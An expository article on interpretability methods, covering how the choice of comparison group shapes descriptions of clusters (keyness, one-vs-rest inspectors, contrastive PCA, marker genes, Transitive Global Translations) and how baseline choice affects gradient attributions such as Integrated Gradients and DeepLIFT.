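Linguists face the same choice when they look for a text's keywords, the words that are unusually frequent in it compared with a reference collection. The help page *thinking about keyness*, from the keyword-finding program WordSmith, illustrates the choice with an apple. A comparison with other apples may show that it is rather sweet, but not what makes it an apple. A comparison with all kinds of fruit shows that it is round and thin-skinned, as apples are. A comparison with cars, carpets and elephants shows only what it has in common with fruit.

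According to WordSmith, the choice generally matters little if the analyst keeps only words with very strong statistical evidence. But a stricter threshold would not help in the review example, because the evidence for "bad" is overwhelming when the comparison group is C and absent when it is B, however many reviews the analyst collects. *The influence of the benchmark corpus on keyword analysis* (2023) compared one collection of texts with several references and found that the keywords varied with the reference in fairly predictable ways. For studies of how language varies between situations, it suggests using either a large general reference or several comparisons.

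In this example, B is both the nearest group and a group with the same predicted class, but these can be different groups. For a group of 9s that resemble 4s, the nearest group may consist of 4s. With YASENN's codes, "nearest" could also mean a group that differs in only one tree's leaf. Comparing code 2-2-2 with code 2-1-2 would then show how the second tree's question divides inputs that the other two trees put in the same leaves.

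A near miss applies the same idea to individual examples. *Explaining with Attribute-based and Relational Near Misses* (2023) contrasts facial expressions of pain with similar expressions of disgust. It distinguishes two ways to get a near miss: changing an example as little as possible until it falls into the other class, or selecting the most similar real example from that class. Selecting a real example guarantees a realistic comparison, but when examples have many features, even the most similar one may not be very similar.

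Comparing a group with inputs that have the opposite outcome helps a reader who wants to know which features are associated with a decision. It does little to explain why the network has several groups with the same outcome, because the features those groups share will probably rank highest. Comparing the group with other inputs in the same predicted class removes those shared features, but a reader who sees only that description may not learn what the class itself looks like. For group A, the description would omit that the reviews rarely contain "bad".

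### Choosing a sample that matches

Matching removes differences that don't interest the analyst. If group A contains many reviews of Steven Spielberg's films, comparing it with negative reviews of the same films removes "Spielberg" from the description and leaves words associated with praise. But matching can also remove too much. If the network does use the director's name, a comparison matched on films cannot show this.

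Abid, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Contrastive Principal Component Analysis*, give a general rule for choosing such a sample: it should contain the structure that the analyst wants to remove. Their method looks for variation inside a group. Ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which data vary most. The contrastive version looks for a direction *v* that maximises

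(variance of the group along *v*) − *α* × (variance of the comparison group along *v*)

where *α* sets how strongly to avoid variation that the comparison group also has. At *α* = 0 this is ordinary PCA.

One test used 270 measurements of protein levels from mice that had received shock therapy, some of which had Down syndrome. Ordinary PCA showed no clear clusters, probably because natural differences such as age and sex dominated. With 135 measurements from mice that had not received shocks as the comparison group, two clusters appeared, which largely matched the mice with and without the syndrome. The comparison group need not match the group being described exactly. In another test, Abid and colleagues placed handwritten 0s and 1s on photographs of grass and used other grass photographs as the comparison group to separate the digits. Photographs of bicycles or the sky worked about as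 well.

The same formula can describe what separates a group from other inputs, but only with a change that looks odd at first. *Supporting Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction Results with Contrastive Learning* (2019) puts the entire dataset, instead of the group alone, on the first side of the subtraction and keeps the inputs outside the group on the second. The reason becomes clear from the variance of the whole dataset. If the group makes up a share *p* of the data and its average differs from that of the rest by *d* along some direction, then

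whole variance = *p* × (group variance) + (1 − *p*) × (rest variance) + *p*(1 − *p*)*d*²

Subtracting the variance of the rest, with *α* = 1, leaves the term *p*(1 − *p*)*d*², so the method favours directions in which the group lies apart from the rest. If the first side contained only the group, *d* would not appear, and the method would find directions in which the group is more spread out than the rest.

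### YASENN's digit and review groups

Zharov and colleagues used one-vs-rest inspectors in both of their experiments with real data. For MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, they fitted the compression trees only to images that the network classified as a 7. Each tree had up to four leaves, each holding at least 2% of those images. After removing the images that the trees imitated worst, they fitted a logistic regression for each group to separate it from all the other MNIST images. The inspectors they report had an AUC of at least 0.996, and they judged the maps of positive and negative pixel weights easy to interpret.

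The groups came from differences among 7s, but about nine in ten of the comparison images were other digits. A pixel that helps to recognise any 7 can therefore get a large weight for every group, even if it doesn't distinguish one way of writing a 7 from another. The maps probably show a mixture of pixels that identify 7s in general and pixels that distinguish the groups.

The high AUC still gives some information about the 7s. The AUC against a pool is the average of the AUCs against its parts, weighted by their size. An inspector that separated 7s from other digits perfectly, but separated one group of 7s from another no better than chance, would score 1 on nine tenths of the comparisons and 0.5 on the rest, for an overall AUC of 0.95. To reach 0.996, it must score at least (0.996 − 0.9) / 0.1 = 0.96 against the other 7s. This minimum is somewhat lower if the group contains a large part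 of the 7s. A regression with one weight per pixel can separate a few hundred training images almost perfectly, so the minimum applies to new images only if the reported AUC does.

So the digit inspectors could probably tell the groups of 7s apart, but their weights don't show which pixels distinguish one group from another. Fitting the same regression to one group against only the other 7s would show this. Pixels that matter for every 7 should then lose most of their weight.

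The review experiment used 12,500 positive and 12,500 negative film reviews. Of the 16 groups, Zharov and colleagues inspected two for which the trees predicted a positive review with near certainty. Each group had more than a thousand reviews. The trees and the network agreed on the class of every review in the first group and 94% of those in the second. A logistic regression with an L1 penalty separated each group from all the other reviews, with an AUC of 0.95 for the first and 0.89 for the second.

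The absence of the word "bad" was the most important feature for both groups. The other nine of the ten most important words differed. For the first group, they were mostly positive words that the reviews contained, and for the second, mostly negative words that the reviews lacked. Zharov and colleagues conclude that the first group holds explicitly positive reviews, while the second holds reviews that merely lack negative words. They add that the network's decisions about the second group may not be entirely trustworthy, because those decisions depend mainly on which words are missing.

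The comparison group allows another interpretation. If the network was usually right, at least half of the comparison reviews were negative, so words that separate positive from negative reviews would rank highly for any positive group. The invented groups show how this can mislead. "Bad" is as rare in A as in B, but fewer of B's reviews contain "great". Comparing B with A and C pooled gives −0.85 for "great" and −2.21 for "bad", so an analyst would describe B as reviews that lack negative words, much like the second group in the experiment.

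The AUCs are again too high for an inspector that detected only the class, which would score at most 0.75 if half of the comparison reviews were negative. Under that assumption, the reported figures imply AUCs of at least 0.90 for the first group and 0.78 for the second against the other positive reviews. If 60% of the comparison reviews were negative, these minimums would be about 0.88 and 0.73. But an inspector may still be separating the reviews by how positive they are, because the trees were almost certain about both groups, whereas some of the other positive reviews were probably lukewarm.

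A more direct test would compare the two inspected groups with each other. If "bad" drops out and the positive words remain, the groups differ as Zharov and colleagues describe, but "bad", the top word in both lists, applies to positive reviews in general. If negative words still separate the groups, the second group's lack of them is not just an effect of the comparison. Counting the reviews in the second group that contain clearly positive words would also help. If most do, there is less reason to doubt the network's decisions about them.

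### Pooled comparison groups

The result of a one-vs-rest comparison depends on how much each group contributes to the pool, even though the analyst is spared choosing which other group matters. In the review example, "great" came first when B and C each supplied half of the pool, but "bad" overtakes it once C supplies more than about 65%. With nine reviews from C for each one from B, the log odds ratios are 2.71 for "great" and −3.12 for "bad", close to those for C alone. Resampling this pool to give B and C equal numbers would change the ratios to 2.49 and −2.21, putting "great" first again.

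Biologists face this problem when they measure the activity of thousands of genes in each of many cells, cluster the cells, and look for marker genes that identify each cluster. According to Bioconductor's *Marker gene detection*, a guide to software for such data, comparing a cluster with the average of all other cells makes the result depend on how common each cell type is. In the worst case, one type that makes up most of the cells determines the top markers of every other cluster, and genes that distinguish the smaller clusters from each other are left out of the top markers.

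One-vs-rest descriptions can fail to distinguish closely related groups even when no group dominates. Sun and Qiu (2024), in *Hierarchical marker genes selection in scRNA-seq analysis*, looked for one-vs-rest markers in 2,638 blood cells from nine clusters. The markers for naive CD4 T cells were also highly active in the closely related memory CD4 T cells, so they hardly helped to tell the two types apart. The same may have happened when VINE, another one-vs-rest method, gave several clusters nearly the same label. Britton noticed that a label was usually more accurate for the merged cluster than, on average, for the two clusters before merging, as one would expect if it described what they had in common.

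Sun and Qiu's remedy is to compare clusters in stages. Their method repeatedly merges the two clusters whose combination leaves the least overlap between markers, stopping when merging no longer helps. It then finds markers for the resulting branches and repeats the process within each branch. For the blood cells, this first separated platelets from the other eight types, then split those eight into two families. Naive and memory T cells are eventually compared with related types, where the markers they share don't help tell them apart.

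On a larger set of blood cells with 13 clusters, a simple classifier that used these markers assigned 88% of new cells to the right type, compared with 74% for one-vs-rest markers. When Sun and Qiu used markers from that dataset to label cells from another one, the figures were 88.1% and 72.3%. On a dataset of pancreas cells with four clearly different clusters, the method made a single one-vs-rest comparison because there was little overlap to remove. So the gain depends on the groups resembling each other, as A and B do. The description also becomes a series of contrasts, so the reader has to keep track of the comparison group at each stage.

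Staged comparisons also need care when one group contains another. Stanford NLP notes, in its treatment of document clusters, that simply comparing a group with its subgroup cannot produce a good label for the larger group, because every document in the subgroup belongs to both. For the reviews, comparing all positive reviews with group A would mostly show how B differs from A. Describing the positive reviews as a whole requires comparing them with C.

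Another solution is to compare the group with each of the others separately and then combine the results. Bioconductor recommends this and discusses several ways of combining them. The mean shows how well a feature works against the average group, and the median shows how well it works against most groups. The minimum is large only if the feature separates the group from every other group, while the maximum can be large because of a single comparison. For group A, "great" has an AUC of 0.75 against B and 0.80 against C, while the absence of "bad" has 0.50 and 0.775. "Great" scores higher on all four measures, and the minimum shows that the absence of "bad" doesn't separate A from B.

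The minimum can be too strict. Bioconductor gives the example of four kinds of T cell: those with only the CD4 marker, only CD8, both, or neither. Each marker is present in two of the four kinds, so neither separates any one kind from all the others. The minimum would therefore discard both markers, even though together they identify all four kinds.

One-vs-rest comparisons can still be useful. Pullin and McCarthy (2024), in *A comparison of marker gene selection methods for single-cell RNA sequencing data*, tested 59 methods on 14 real datasets and more than 170 simulated ones. Most methods performed well, although the researchers had expected the unequal group sizes and the mixed contents of the pooled group to cause difficulties. Simple methods stood out, including a logistic regression applied gene by gene in one-vs-rest comparisons. However, the task was to recognise cell types from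 their marker genes, which is more like telling a 7 from other digits than telling two groups of 7s apart, so the result offers less reassurance about YASENN's groups.

A close comparison group can even be the worse choice. In *CSM-SD*, Kralj Novak, Lavrač and colleagues (2009) looked for rules that distinguish thrombotic strokes, caused by a clot that forms in a brain artery, from embolic strokes, caused by a clot that travels there from elsewhere. Their data covered 80 patients with thrombotic strokes, 125 with embolic strokes and 91 with stroke-like symptoms but normal brain scans. Comparing the two kinds of stroke directly gave rules that separated them well but that a medical expert found unintuitive.

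One of these rules for embolic stroke required a family history of stroke, smoking, no aspirin and a diastolic blood pressure below 112.5. It fitted 28 embolic patients and only 4 thrombotic ones. But according to Kralj Novak and colleagues, it practically describes healthy people with a family history of stroke. This could not show up in the direct comparison, because everyone in it had had a stroke. So they compared each kind of stroke with all the other patients, including those with normal scans, and the expert judged the results better. They also point out that doctors are more used to asking how patients with a disease differ from everyone else than how two forms of a disease differ from each other.

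The best comparison depends partly on what the reader already knows. A doctor who knows what stroke patients have in common might still want the direct contrast, if it comes with a description of each group by itself. When a pooled comparison group is the right choice, its results are easier to check if the analyst reports them separately for each part of the pool. In an example from Ofek, the rule for one cluster also covers 20 inputs from two other clusters. A single separation error doesn't show how many come from each.

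### When the number of comparison inputs matters

Resampling can also change the ratio of group members to comparison inputs without changing the mix within either set. Analysts often do this because a group may have a few hundred members while the rest of the data has a million inputs. Suppose they randomly keep a fraction *k*₁ of the members and *k*₀ of the comparison inputs. This multiplies the odds that a remaining input belongs to the group by *k*₁/*k*₀, whatever its features, which adds log(*k*₁/*k*₀) to the log-odds. If the true log-odds are a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, only the constant changes and the weights stay the same.

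Fithian and Hastie (2013) show in *Local case-control sampling* that this reassurance fails when a weighted sum is only an approximation. In their invented example, 10% of people have a family history of a rare disease, and half of all people eat oatmeal. Oatmeal lowers the log-odds of disease from −5 to −10 for people without a family history, but raises them from −4 to −1 for people with one. A regression with one weight for oatmeal and one for family history can't represent both effects, so it can only fit a compromise between them.

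The weight for oatmeal is 1.4 in the full population, which suggests that oatmeal is dangerous, but −0.83 in a sample with equal numbers of sick and healthy people, which suggests that it protects against the disease. People without a family history hardly ever get the disease in the full population, so the regression's estimates of their log-odds can be far off without changing its predicted probabilities much. Resampling to equal numbers adds about 3.8 to everyone's log-odds. Differences among people without a family history then matter far more, and there are nine times as many of these people as there are people with a family history.

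Pooling different groups is a common cause of such an approximation. In the review example, a weighted sum fits A against B exactly, and A against C, but not A against the pool. The ratio of comparison reviews to reviews in A has only a tiny effect here, with the weight of "bad" moving from −2.06 when the numbers are equal to −2.03 when the comparison reviews vastly outnumber those in A. With thousands of words and many groups in the pool, nobody can tell in advance whether the effect will be small, so it is worth refitting an inspector with a different ratio to see which weights change.

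When there are too many comparison inputs to use them all, choosing them at random isn't necessarily best. Fithian and Hastie note that a comparison input similar to the members is often more informative than one that clearly doesn't belong. Their method fits a rough first model, preferentially keeps the inputs whose labels that model predicts poorly, and then corrects the weights for the biased selection. Without this correction, the description would be based on a different comparison group, made up mostly of inputs that closely resemble the members.

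### Making several comparisons agree

Comparing every pair of groups avoids pooling, but the results may contradict one another. They are consistent in the review example, where the weight of "great" is 2.23 for A against B and 0.54 for B against C, which add up to the 2.77 for A against C. The weights add up because each is a difference between two log-odds, and the log-odds for B cancel. Weights from separate regressions with an L1 penalty may not add up this way. One regression might select "Steven" for A against B, another might select "Spielberg" for B against C, and the one for A against C might select neither.

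*Explaining Groups of Points in Low-Dimensional Representations* (Plumb, Terhorst and colleagues, 2020) introduces Transitive Global Translations (TGT), a method that keeps the comparisons consistent with one another. It starts from a model that compresses each input to a few numbers, often two, so that people can plot the inputs and see groups. For each pair of groups, TGT looks for a shift, a list of amounts to add to the input features, that makes the model place members of the first group where it places the second. The shift describes the difference between the groups, for example "raise petal width by 0.5 and leave everything else alone".

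For a shift *δ*ᵢⱼ from group *i* to group *j*, TGT minimises

loss = (distance from *r*(*m*ᵢ + *δ*ᵢⱼ) to the centre of group *j*)² + *λ* × (sum of the absolute values in *δ*ᵢⱼ)

where *m*ᵢ is the average member of group *i*, and the centre of group *j* is its average position after compression. The second term is an L1 penalty, which keeps the shift sparse. Unlike a logistic regression on the inputs, this inspector uses the model that produced the groups, and needs to be able to compute how its output changes with its input.

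Plumb and colleagues want the shifts to have two properties. Symmetry means that the shift from *j* to *i* is the reverse of the shift from *i* to *j*. Transitivity means that going from *i* to *j* and then from *j* to *k* is the same as going directly from *i* to *k*. TGT ensures both by storing only the shifts from one reference group, numbered 0, and computing all the others from them:

*δ*ᵢⱼ = *δ*₀ⱼ − *δ*₀ᵢ

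Since *δ*ᵢⱼ = *δ*₀ⱼ − *δ*₀ᵢ, swapping *i* and *j* reverses its sign, which gives symmetry. Adding *δ*ᵢⱼ and *δ*ⱼₖ cancels *δ*₀ⱼ and leaves *δ*₀ₖ − *δ*₀ᵢ, which is *δ*ᵢₖ. During fitting, TGT repeatedly picks two groups at random, computes the loss for the shift between them, and adjusts the stored shifts used to calculate that shift.

The best solution doesn't depend on which group is the reference. Suppose group 3 becomes the reference. Subtracting *δ*₀₃ from every stored shift gives the shifts from group 3, and the differences between them stay the same, so any consistent set of shifts can start from any group. The loss, including the penalty, also applies to the shifts between randomly chosen pairs, so it doesn't favour the reference. If the penalty applied only to the stored shifts, the choice would matter, because TGT would then tend to produce shorter descriptions for comparisons with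 the reference. TGT uses the reference only to store the shifts, and the comparison group for each description is still the other group in the pair.

Plumb and colleagues tested TGT on 400 invented data points with four features. The first two, *x*₁ and *x*₂, are each close to either 0 or 1, which gives four groups. The third is noise, and the fourth, *x*₄, is a copy of *x*₁ with a little noise added. A network compressed each point to two numbers, and the four groups were visible in the result. The table compares TGT's shifts with plain differences between the groups' averages.

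| Comparison | Method | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *x*₃ | *x*₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 to 1 | TGT | −1.09 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Group 0 to 1 | averages | −1.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | −1.03 |
| Group 0 to 2 | TGT | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Group 0 to 2 | averages | −0.01 | 0.97 | 0.06 | −0.03 |
| Group 0 to 3 | TGT | −0.99 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Group 0 to 3 | averages | −1.02 | 1.03 | −0.01 | −1.03 |

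Both methods moved the points equally well, but TGT left out *x*₄. This shows that changing *x*₁ alone was enough to move points between groups in this model. The averages are also correct, because *x*₄ does differ between groups 0 and 1. Plumb and colleagues interpret the omission of *x*₄ as finding the causal structure of the data, since *x*₁ and *x*₂ produce the groups and *x*₄ is only a consequence of *x*₁. That seems too strong, because a sparse shift needs only one of two near-duplicates, and the data contain little to show that *x*₄ is the copy.

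Sparsity is more useful when there are many features. In a dataset of gene activity in single cells, the difference between the averages of two groups had many hundreds of nonzero entries. When the researchers kept only the 250 largest, the shifted cells mostly missed the target group, while TGT's shift with 250 entries worked much better.

In another test, Plumb and colleagues took one group from a real dataset, changed one or two of its features, and added the altered copies to the data as a new group. TGT identified the changed features and roughly how far they had moved. Its descriptions of the differences between the original groups stayed much the same, even after the researchers retrained the compressing model on the enlarged dataset. A one-vs-rest description can change whenever a group is added, because the new group enters the comparison pool.

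TGT applies the same shift to every member of a group, so it can't express a difference in spread. If one group is tightly packed and the other is scattered, a shifted copy of the first will land inside the second but fill only part of it. Consistency also can't be added afterwards to just any method. The researchers also tried Integrated Gradients, which scores an input's features relative to a baseline input, and averaged the scores over all pairs of members from two groups. The resulting comparisons were inconsistent with one another because each pair of groups had its own reference.

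### Comparing households with the poor

In *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, Carrillo, Cantú and colleagues (2021) changed the comparison group in a system that people use. Governments in developing countries often lack reliable data on incomes, so they estimate a household's income from features such as education, housing and possessions, and use the estimate to decide who gets help. The most accurate model was too complex to read directly, but social workers needed to see why it gave a particular household a high or low estimate.

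The explanation covers one household instead of a group, but the comparison works in a similar way. For each feature *j*, the basic method replaces the household's value with every value *v* that occurs in the database and records how much the estimated income changes:

importance of *j* = sum over *v* of (share of households with *v*) × (original estimate − estimate with *v*)

When the values come from the whole database, the importance measures how much the household's own value adds to its estimate compared with households in general. Carrillo and colleagues then took the values only from households below the poverty line, so that the importance measured what the household's value adds compared with those households.

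Suppose a household owns a refrigerator and its estimated monthly income would be $50 lower without one. If 90% of all households own a refrigerator, replacing this household's value with that of a random household changes the estimate in only 10% of cases, so the importance is just $5 because owning one is ordinary. If we compare the same household only with poor households, 40% of which own a refrigerator, the importance rises to $30, which helps explain why the model doesn't classify this household as poor.

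Comparing applicants with households below the poverty line fits the decision better, because a rejected applicant wants to know how their household differs from those that qualify. Carrillo and colleagues note that other methods use a reference group with the same predicted label, to show that a case resembles others with the same result. For a household that the model considers poor, the households below the poverty line are largely such a group, so the same comparison shows resemblance instead of difference.

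Replacing one value at a time can also create impossible households, such as one with a ten-year-old who has a graduate degree, and the model's estimate for these means little. The researchers therefore divided people into eight subsets by age and formal employment, and changed related features together. They also replaced features in pairs and gave more weight to common combinations. Choosing a suitable reference group doesn't remove this problem, because a value that is common among poor households may still not fit the rest of a particular household. An inspector that compares groups of real inputs avoids the problem because it doesn't invent any inputs.

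Social workers in Costa Rica use the system to assess households. A chart compares each household with a named reference group, the median household in poverty, on housing, possessions, occupation and social characteristics. A reader can see, for example, that the model classified a household as not poor because its possessions suggest a higher income than those of the median poor household.

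## The baseline input in gradient attribution

Like the method Carrillo and colleagues apply to households, gradient attribution methods score the features of a single input, but most of them compare that input with just one reference input, the baseline. They also need access to the model's gradient, the rate at which the output changes when each feature changes slightly.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced the best-known of these methods, Integrated Gradients. It turns the baseline *x*′ into the input *x* along a straight line, so that all features reach their final values together. The attribution of feature *i* is the total change in that feature multiplied by its average gradient along the line:

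IGᵢ(*x*) = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ d*α*

Here *F* is the model's output, and *α* runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Averaging the gradient at 20 to 300 evenly spaced points is usually accurate to within 5%.

The gradient at the input alone can be misleading because a network's output often levels off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At *x* = 2 the gradient is 0, which suggests that *x* doesn't matter. But with a baseline of 0, the average gradient between the baseline and the input is 0.5 and *x* changes by 2. Multiplying these gives an attribution of 1, which is the function's full increase.

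Integrated Gradients has a property called completeness: the attributions add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline.

IG₁(*x*) + IG₂(*x*) + … = *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′)

Completeness holds because, on each small step along the line, the change in output is the sum of each feature's gradient times its change. Adding up the steps gives the total change in output on one side and the sum of the attributions on the other. The analyst can also use completeness to check the calculation, since attributions that don't add up to the total change in output mean that it needs more points along the line.

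Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not each feature's share. For example, the function *f* = *x*₁ × *x*₂ has an output of 2 at the input (1, 2). Its gradient is *x*₂ for *x*₁ and *x*₁ for *x*₂. The straight line from the baseline (0, 0) to the input passes through the points (*α*, 2*α*). Along this line, *x*₁ changes by 1 with an average gradient of 1, so its attribution is 1. *x*₂ changes by 2 with an average gradient of 0.5, so its attribution is also 1. If the baseline is (1, 0) instead, *x*₁ doesn't change, so its attribution is 0. *x*₂ changes by 2 with a constant gradient of 1, so its attribution is 2.

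| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Attribution of *x*₁ | Attribution of *x*₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 2) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (2, 1) | 2 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

The output is 0 at each of the first three baselines, but each feature's share of the total attribution ranges from none to all. The output at the baseline (2, 1) is the same as at the input, so the attributions sum to zero.

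The straight line from the baseline to the input is also a choice. Suppose the output is the smaller of *x*₁ and *x*₂, the input is (1, 3) and the baseline is (0, 0). Along the line, *x*₁ is always the smaller, so it gets the whole attribution of 1. Another method changes the features one at a time and averages over the possible orders, which gives each feature 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line, partly because it needs far fewer calculations, but they admit that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

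### Sensitivity and contribution

*Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona et al., 2017) distinguishes two kinds of attribution that a gradient can help to compute. Local attribution describes how the output responds to a tiny change in a feature, while global attribution describes how much the feature contributes relative to a baseline. Both concern a single input, despite the name "global".

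They illustrate the difference with two investments, whose combined value after ten years is 1.05 × *x*₁ + 10 × *x*₂, where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the dollars put into each. An extra dollar adds $1.05 to the final value in the first investment and $10 in the second. But if someone put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributed $105,000 and the second only $10,000, relative to a baseline of investing nothing. If the person would have put $100,000 into the first investment anyway, the right baseline is ($100,000, $0), and the first investment contributes nothing.

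A simpler method, gradient times input, multiplies each feature's value by its gradient at the input. The analyst doesn't choose a baseline, but the method implicitly uses zero, because multiplying by *x*ᵢ is the same as multiplying by its change from zero. The method also lacks completeness. For *x*₁ × *x*₂ at (1, 2), it gives each feature 2, for a total of 4, but the output is 2.

DeepLIFT uses an explicit baseline but avoids calculating gradients at many points. It runs the baseline and the input through the network and records every unit's activation for both. It then works backwards from the output, replacing the gradient at each nonlinear unit with the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input. For the function that levels off at 1, this gives the correct attribution of 1 in a single backward pass. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT usually came close to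 Integrated Gradients on digits, photographs and film reviews. It did worse in a text network that multiplies activations together, where its attributions no longer have to add up to the change in the network's output.

In a linear model, all three methods give the same attributions if they use the same baseline. Each feature's attribution is then its weight times the difference between its value and its baseline value, *w*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ).

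### What each baseline treats as absent

Most networks need a value for every feature, so an analyst can't leave one out. The baseline instead supplies a value that stands for absence. Ancona and colleagues point out that this value is ambiguous because it can also occur in an ordinary input. For example, the black pixels used to represent absence in a baseline may be part of a black cat in a photograph.

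| Baseline | What it treats as absent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros, or a black image | light, or any amount of a feature | features that are already zero get no attribution |
| Blurred copy of the input | fine detail | favours pixels that differ from their neighbours |
| Average input | whatever is unusual about the input | the average may not be a possible input |
| Random noise | recognisable structure | some pixels match the noise by chance |
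| Farthest possible input | the input's actual values | still carries information about the input |
| Input with a neutral prediction | evidence for one class over another | many different inputs qualify |
| Input from another class | what puts the input in its class | may also differ in unrelated ways |

A black baseline gives black pixels an attribution of 0, however much the network relies on them, because the factor *x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ in the formula is 0 for those pixels. A baseline of any other constant colour has the same effect on pixels of that colour. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, illustrate the problem with a photograph of a killer whale, where the black parts of the whale get no attribution. In their medical example, a patient has a blood sugar level of zero, which would be fatal, but a baseline of zeros would attribute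 none of the model's prediction of high risk to blood sugar.

Whether zero means black depends on how the analyst prepares the data. Ancona and colleagues scaled their pixel values to between −1 and 1, so their baseline of zeros was mid-grey. In one of their networks, Integrated Gradients gave high attributions to the empty space in the middle of a handwritten 0. This makes sense because a stroke there would suggest another digit. With a black baseline, that black space would have received zero attribution.

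Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gives an output close to zero. The near-zero output means that the attributions divide up the network's output for the input being explained, so a reader can ignore the baseline. The baseline should also lack signal because an image can score zero and still have content. For example, someone could imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope until the network's score for "elephant" was zero. With this picture as the baseline, the attributions for a picture of an elephant would partly reflect the microscope.

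For text, they use a baseline in which each word is represented by a list of zeros, which matches no real word. They chose it because training tends to give unimportant words small numbers, so they treat all zeros as the extreme case of an unimportant word. In a network that predicts what kind of answer a question calls for, this baseline gave sensible results, such as a high attribution for "how many" in questions about numbers. The attributions also exposed a flaw in the network, which treated the name "charles" as evidence for a yes-or-no question.

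### Tests on photographs and tables

Sturmfels and colleagues compared baselines on 1,000 photographs that a network had classified correctly. For each baseline, they ranked the pixels by attribution, removed the highest-ranked ones by either blurring them or replacing them with an average value, and measured how quickly the output for the correct class fell. A fast fall suggests that the network relied on those pixels.

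Uniform random noise did better than most other baselines, as did averaging the attributions over many training images. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring. This may reflect the test more than the baseline, because both then use blurring to represent missing information. In another test, the researchers removed a box around the centre of the attributions. All the baselines did about equally well and only slightly better than random attributions, probably because the main object is usually in the middle of the photograph. Sturmfels and colleagues do not name a best baseline.

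Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021), in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, ran a similar comparison on tabular data. They tried six baselines with each of four attribution methods on five datasets, which had between 11 and 561 features and included data on credit card transactions, emails and criminal defendants. They then replaced the most highly attributed features with random noise and measured the drop in the classifier's F1 score, an accuracy measure that balances missed cases against false alarms.

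In the tests on tables, constant values, blurring, averages of training data, and noise centred on the input's own values all did well on average. Uniform noise and the farthest possible input often did little better than choosing features at random. Haug and colleagues suggest that these two baselines lie too far from the real data. That may be right for tables, but uniform noise did well in the photograph tests even though it looks nothing like a photograph. The test on tables also used noise to remove features, yet uniform noise often scored poorly there, so a match between baseline and test doesn't guarantee a good score.

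The success of constant values is weaker evidence for a zero baseline than it seems, because Haug and colleagues had rescaled every continuous feature to have a mean of zero. If the constant was zero, the baseline was therefore the average of each of these features. A baseline of zeros in the original units might have done much worse.

### Baselines with a neutral prediction

Some researchers define absence by the model's prediction instead of the input. Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, recommend a baseline on the decision boundary, where a two-class classifier gives each class a probability of 0.5. It should also lie within the range of the data and be the nearest such point to the input. Otherwise, they argue, the line from the baseline to the input may cross the boundary again and pick up gradients from an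 unrelated part of it.

Their algorithm finds points on the boundary by starting from an input and repeatedly moving it towards a random member of the class the network currently considers less likely. The steps shrink as the probability approaches 0.5. The algorithm found the same boundary as an exact method on two artificial two-feature datasets. They also tested it on artificial data with three features and on 2,500 simulated brain images. With the recommended baseline, all the attributions in their examples were positive, while other baselines gave a mixture of positive and negative values.

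The positive values are not evidence that the attributions are right, because they largely follow from choosing the nearest point. Suppose the classifier's score is a weighted sum *s*, with the boundary at *s* = 0. Leaving aside the condition about the range of the data, the nearest boundary point is

*x*′ = *x* − *sw* / (*w*₁² + *w*₂² + …)

and the attribution of feature *i* is therefore

*w*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) = *s* × *w*ᵢ² / (*w*₁² + *w*₂² + …)

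A squared weight can't be negative, so every attribution has the same sign as the score. Each feature's share of the score is also the same for every input. In the example of praise and length, where the weights were 4 and −4, each feature would get half of every review's score, even for a short review full of praise. With a curved boundary the shares vary, but they still depend more on the direction of the nearest stretch of boundary than on what is notable about the input. Morasso and colleagues advise analysts to look at the average gradients and the differences from the baseline separately, since multiplying them loses the signs. In the linear case, looking at them separately restores the signs but leaves the proportions the same for every input.

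*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) applies the idea of a neutral prediction to networks with many classes, using as its reference a prediction that gives every class the same probability. The method plans a series of intermediate predictions between the network's actual prediction and the uniform one. It then changes the input in small steps so that the network's predictions roughly follow this series, and accumulates the gradients along the way.

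The method spaces the intermediate predictions evenly by Fisher–Rao distance, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. By this measure, going from 99% to 98% in a two-class problem is about four times as far as going from 51% to 50%. The method therefore takes more steps where the network is nearly certain, which is where the output is often flat in ordinary Integrated Gradients. Across six networks that classify photographs, it improved most clearly on one measure of attribution quality and was competitive on the others.

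FRInGe removes the need to choose a baseline image, but its path still ends at an image, and completeness holds relative to the output there. Many images can produce the same neutral prediction but lead to different attributions, as with the three baselines for *x*₁ × *x*₂ that all gave an output of 0. The method's rules for changing the image, which include a preference for smooth changes, determine which of these images it reaches. It may also stop before the prediction is uniform.

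### Baselines from another class

A disease may appear in medical data as a missing signal. In some disorders of the oesophagus, for example, pressure recordings lack the waves that normally accompany swallowing. A baseline of zeros matches the diseased recording where it is abnormal, so those places get no attribution. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, therefore use a counterfactual baseline, an artificial image of the same patient's scan without the disease. One version comes from a diffusion model, which adds noise to the scan and then removes it while steering towards a healthy result. Another comes from an autoencoder, which compresses the scan and adjusts the compressed version until the classifier classifies it as healthy.

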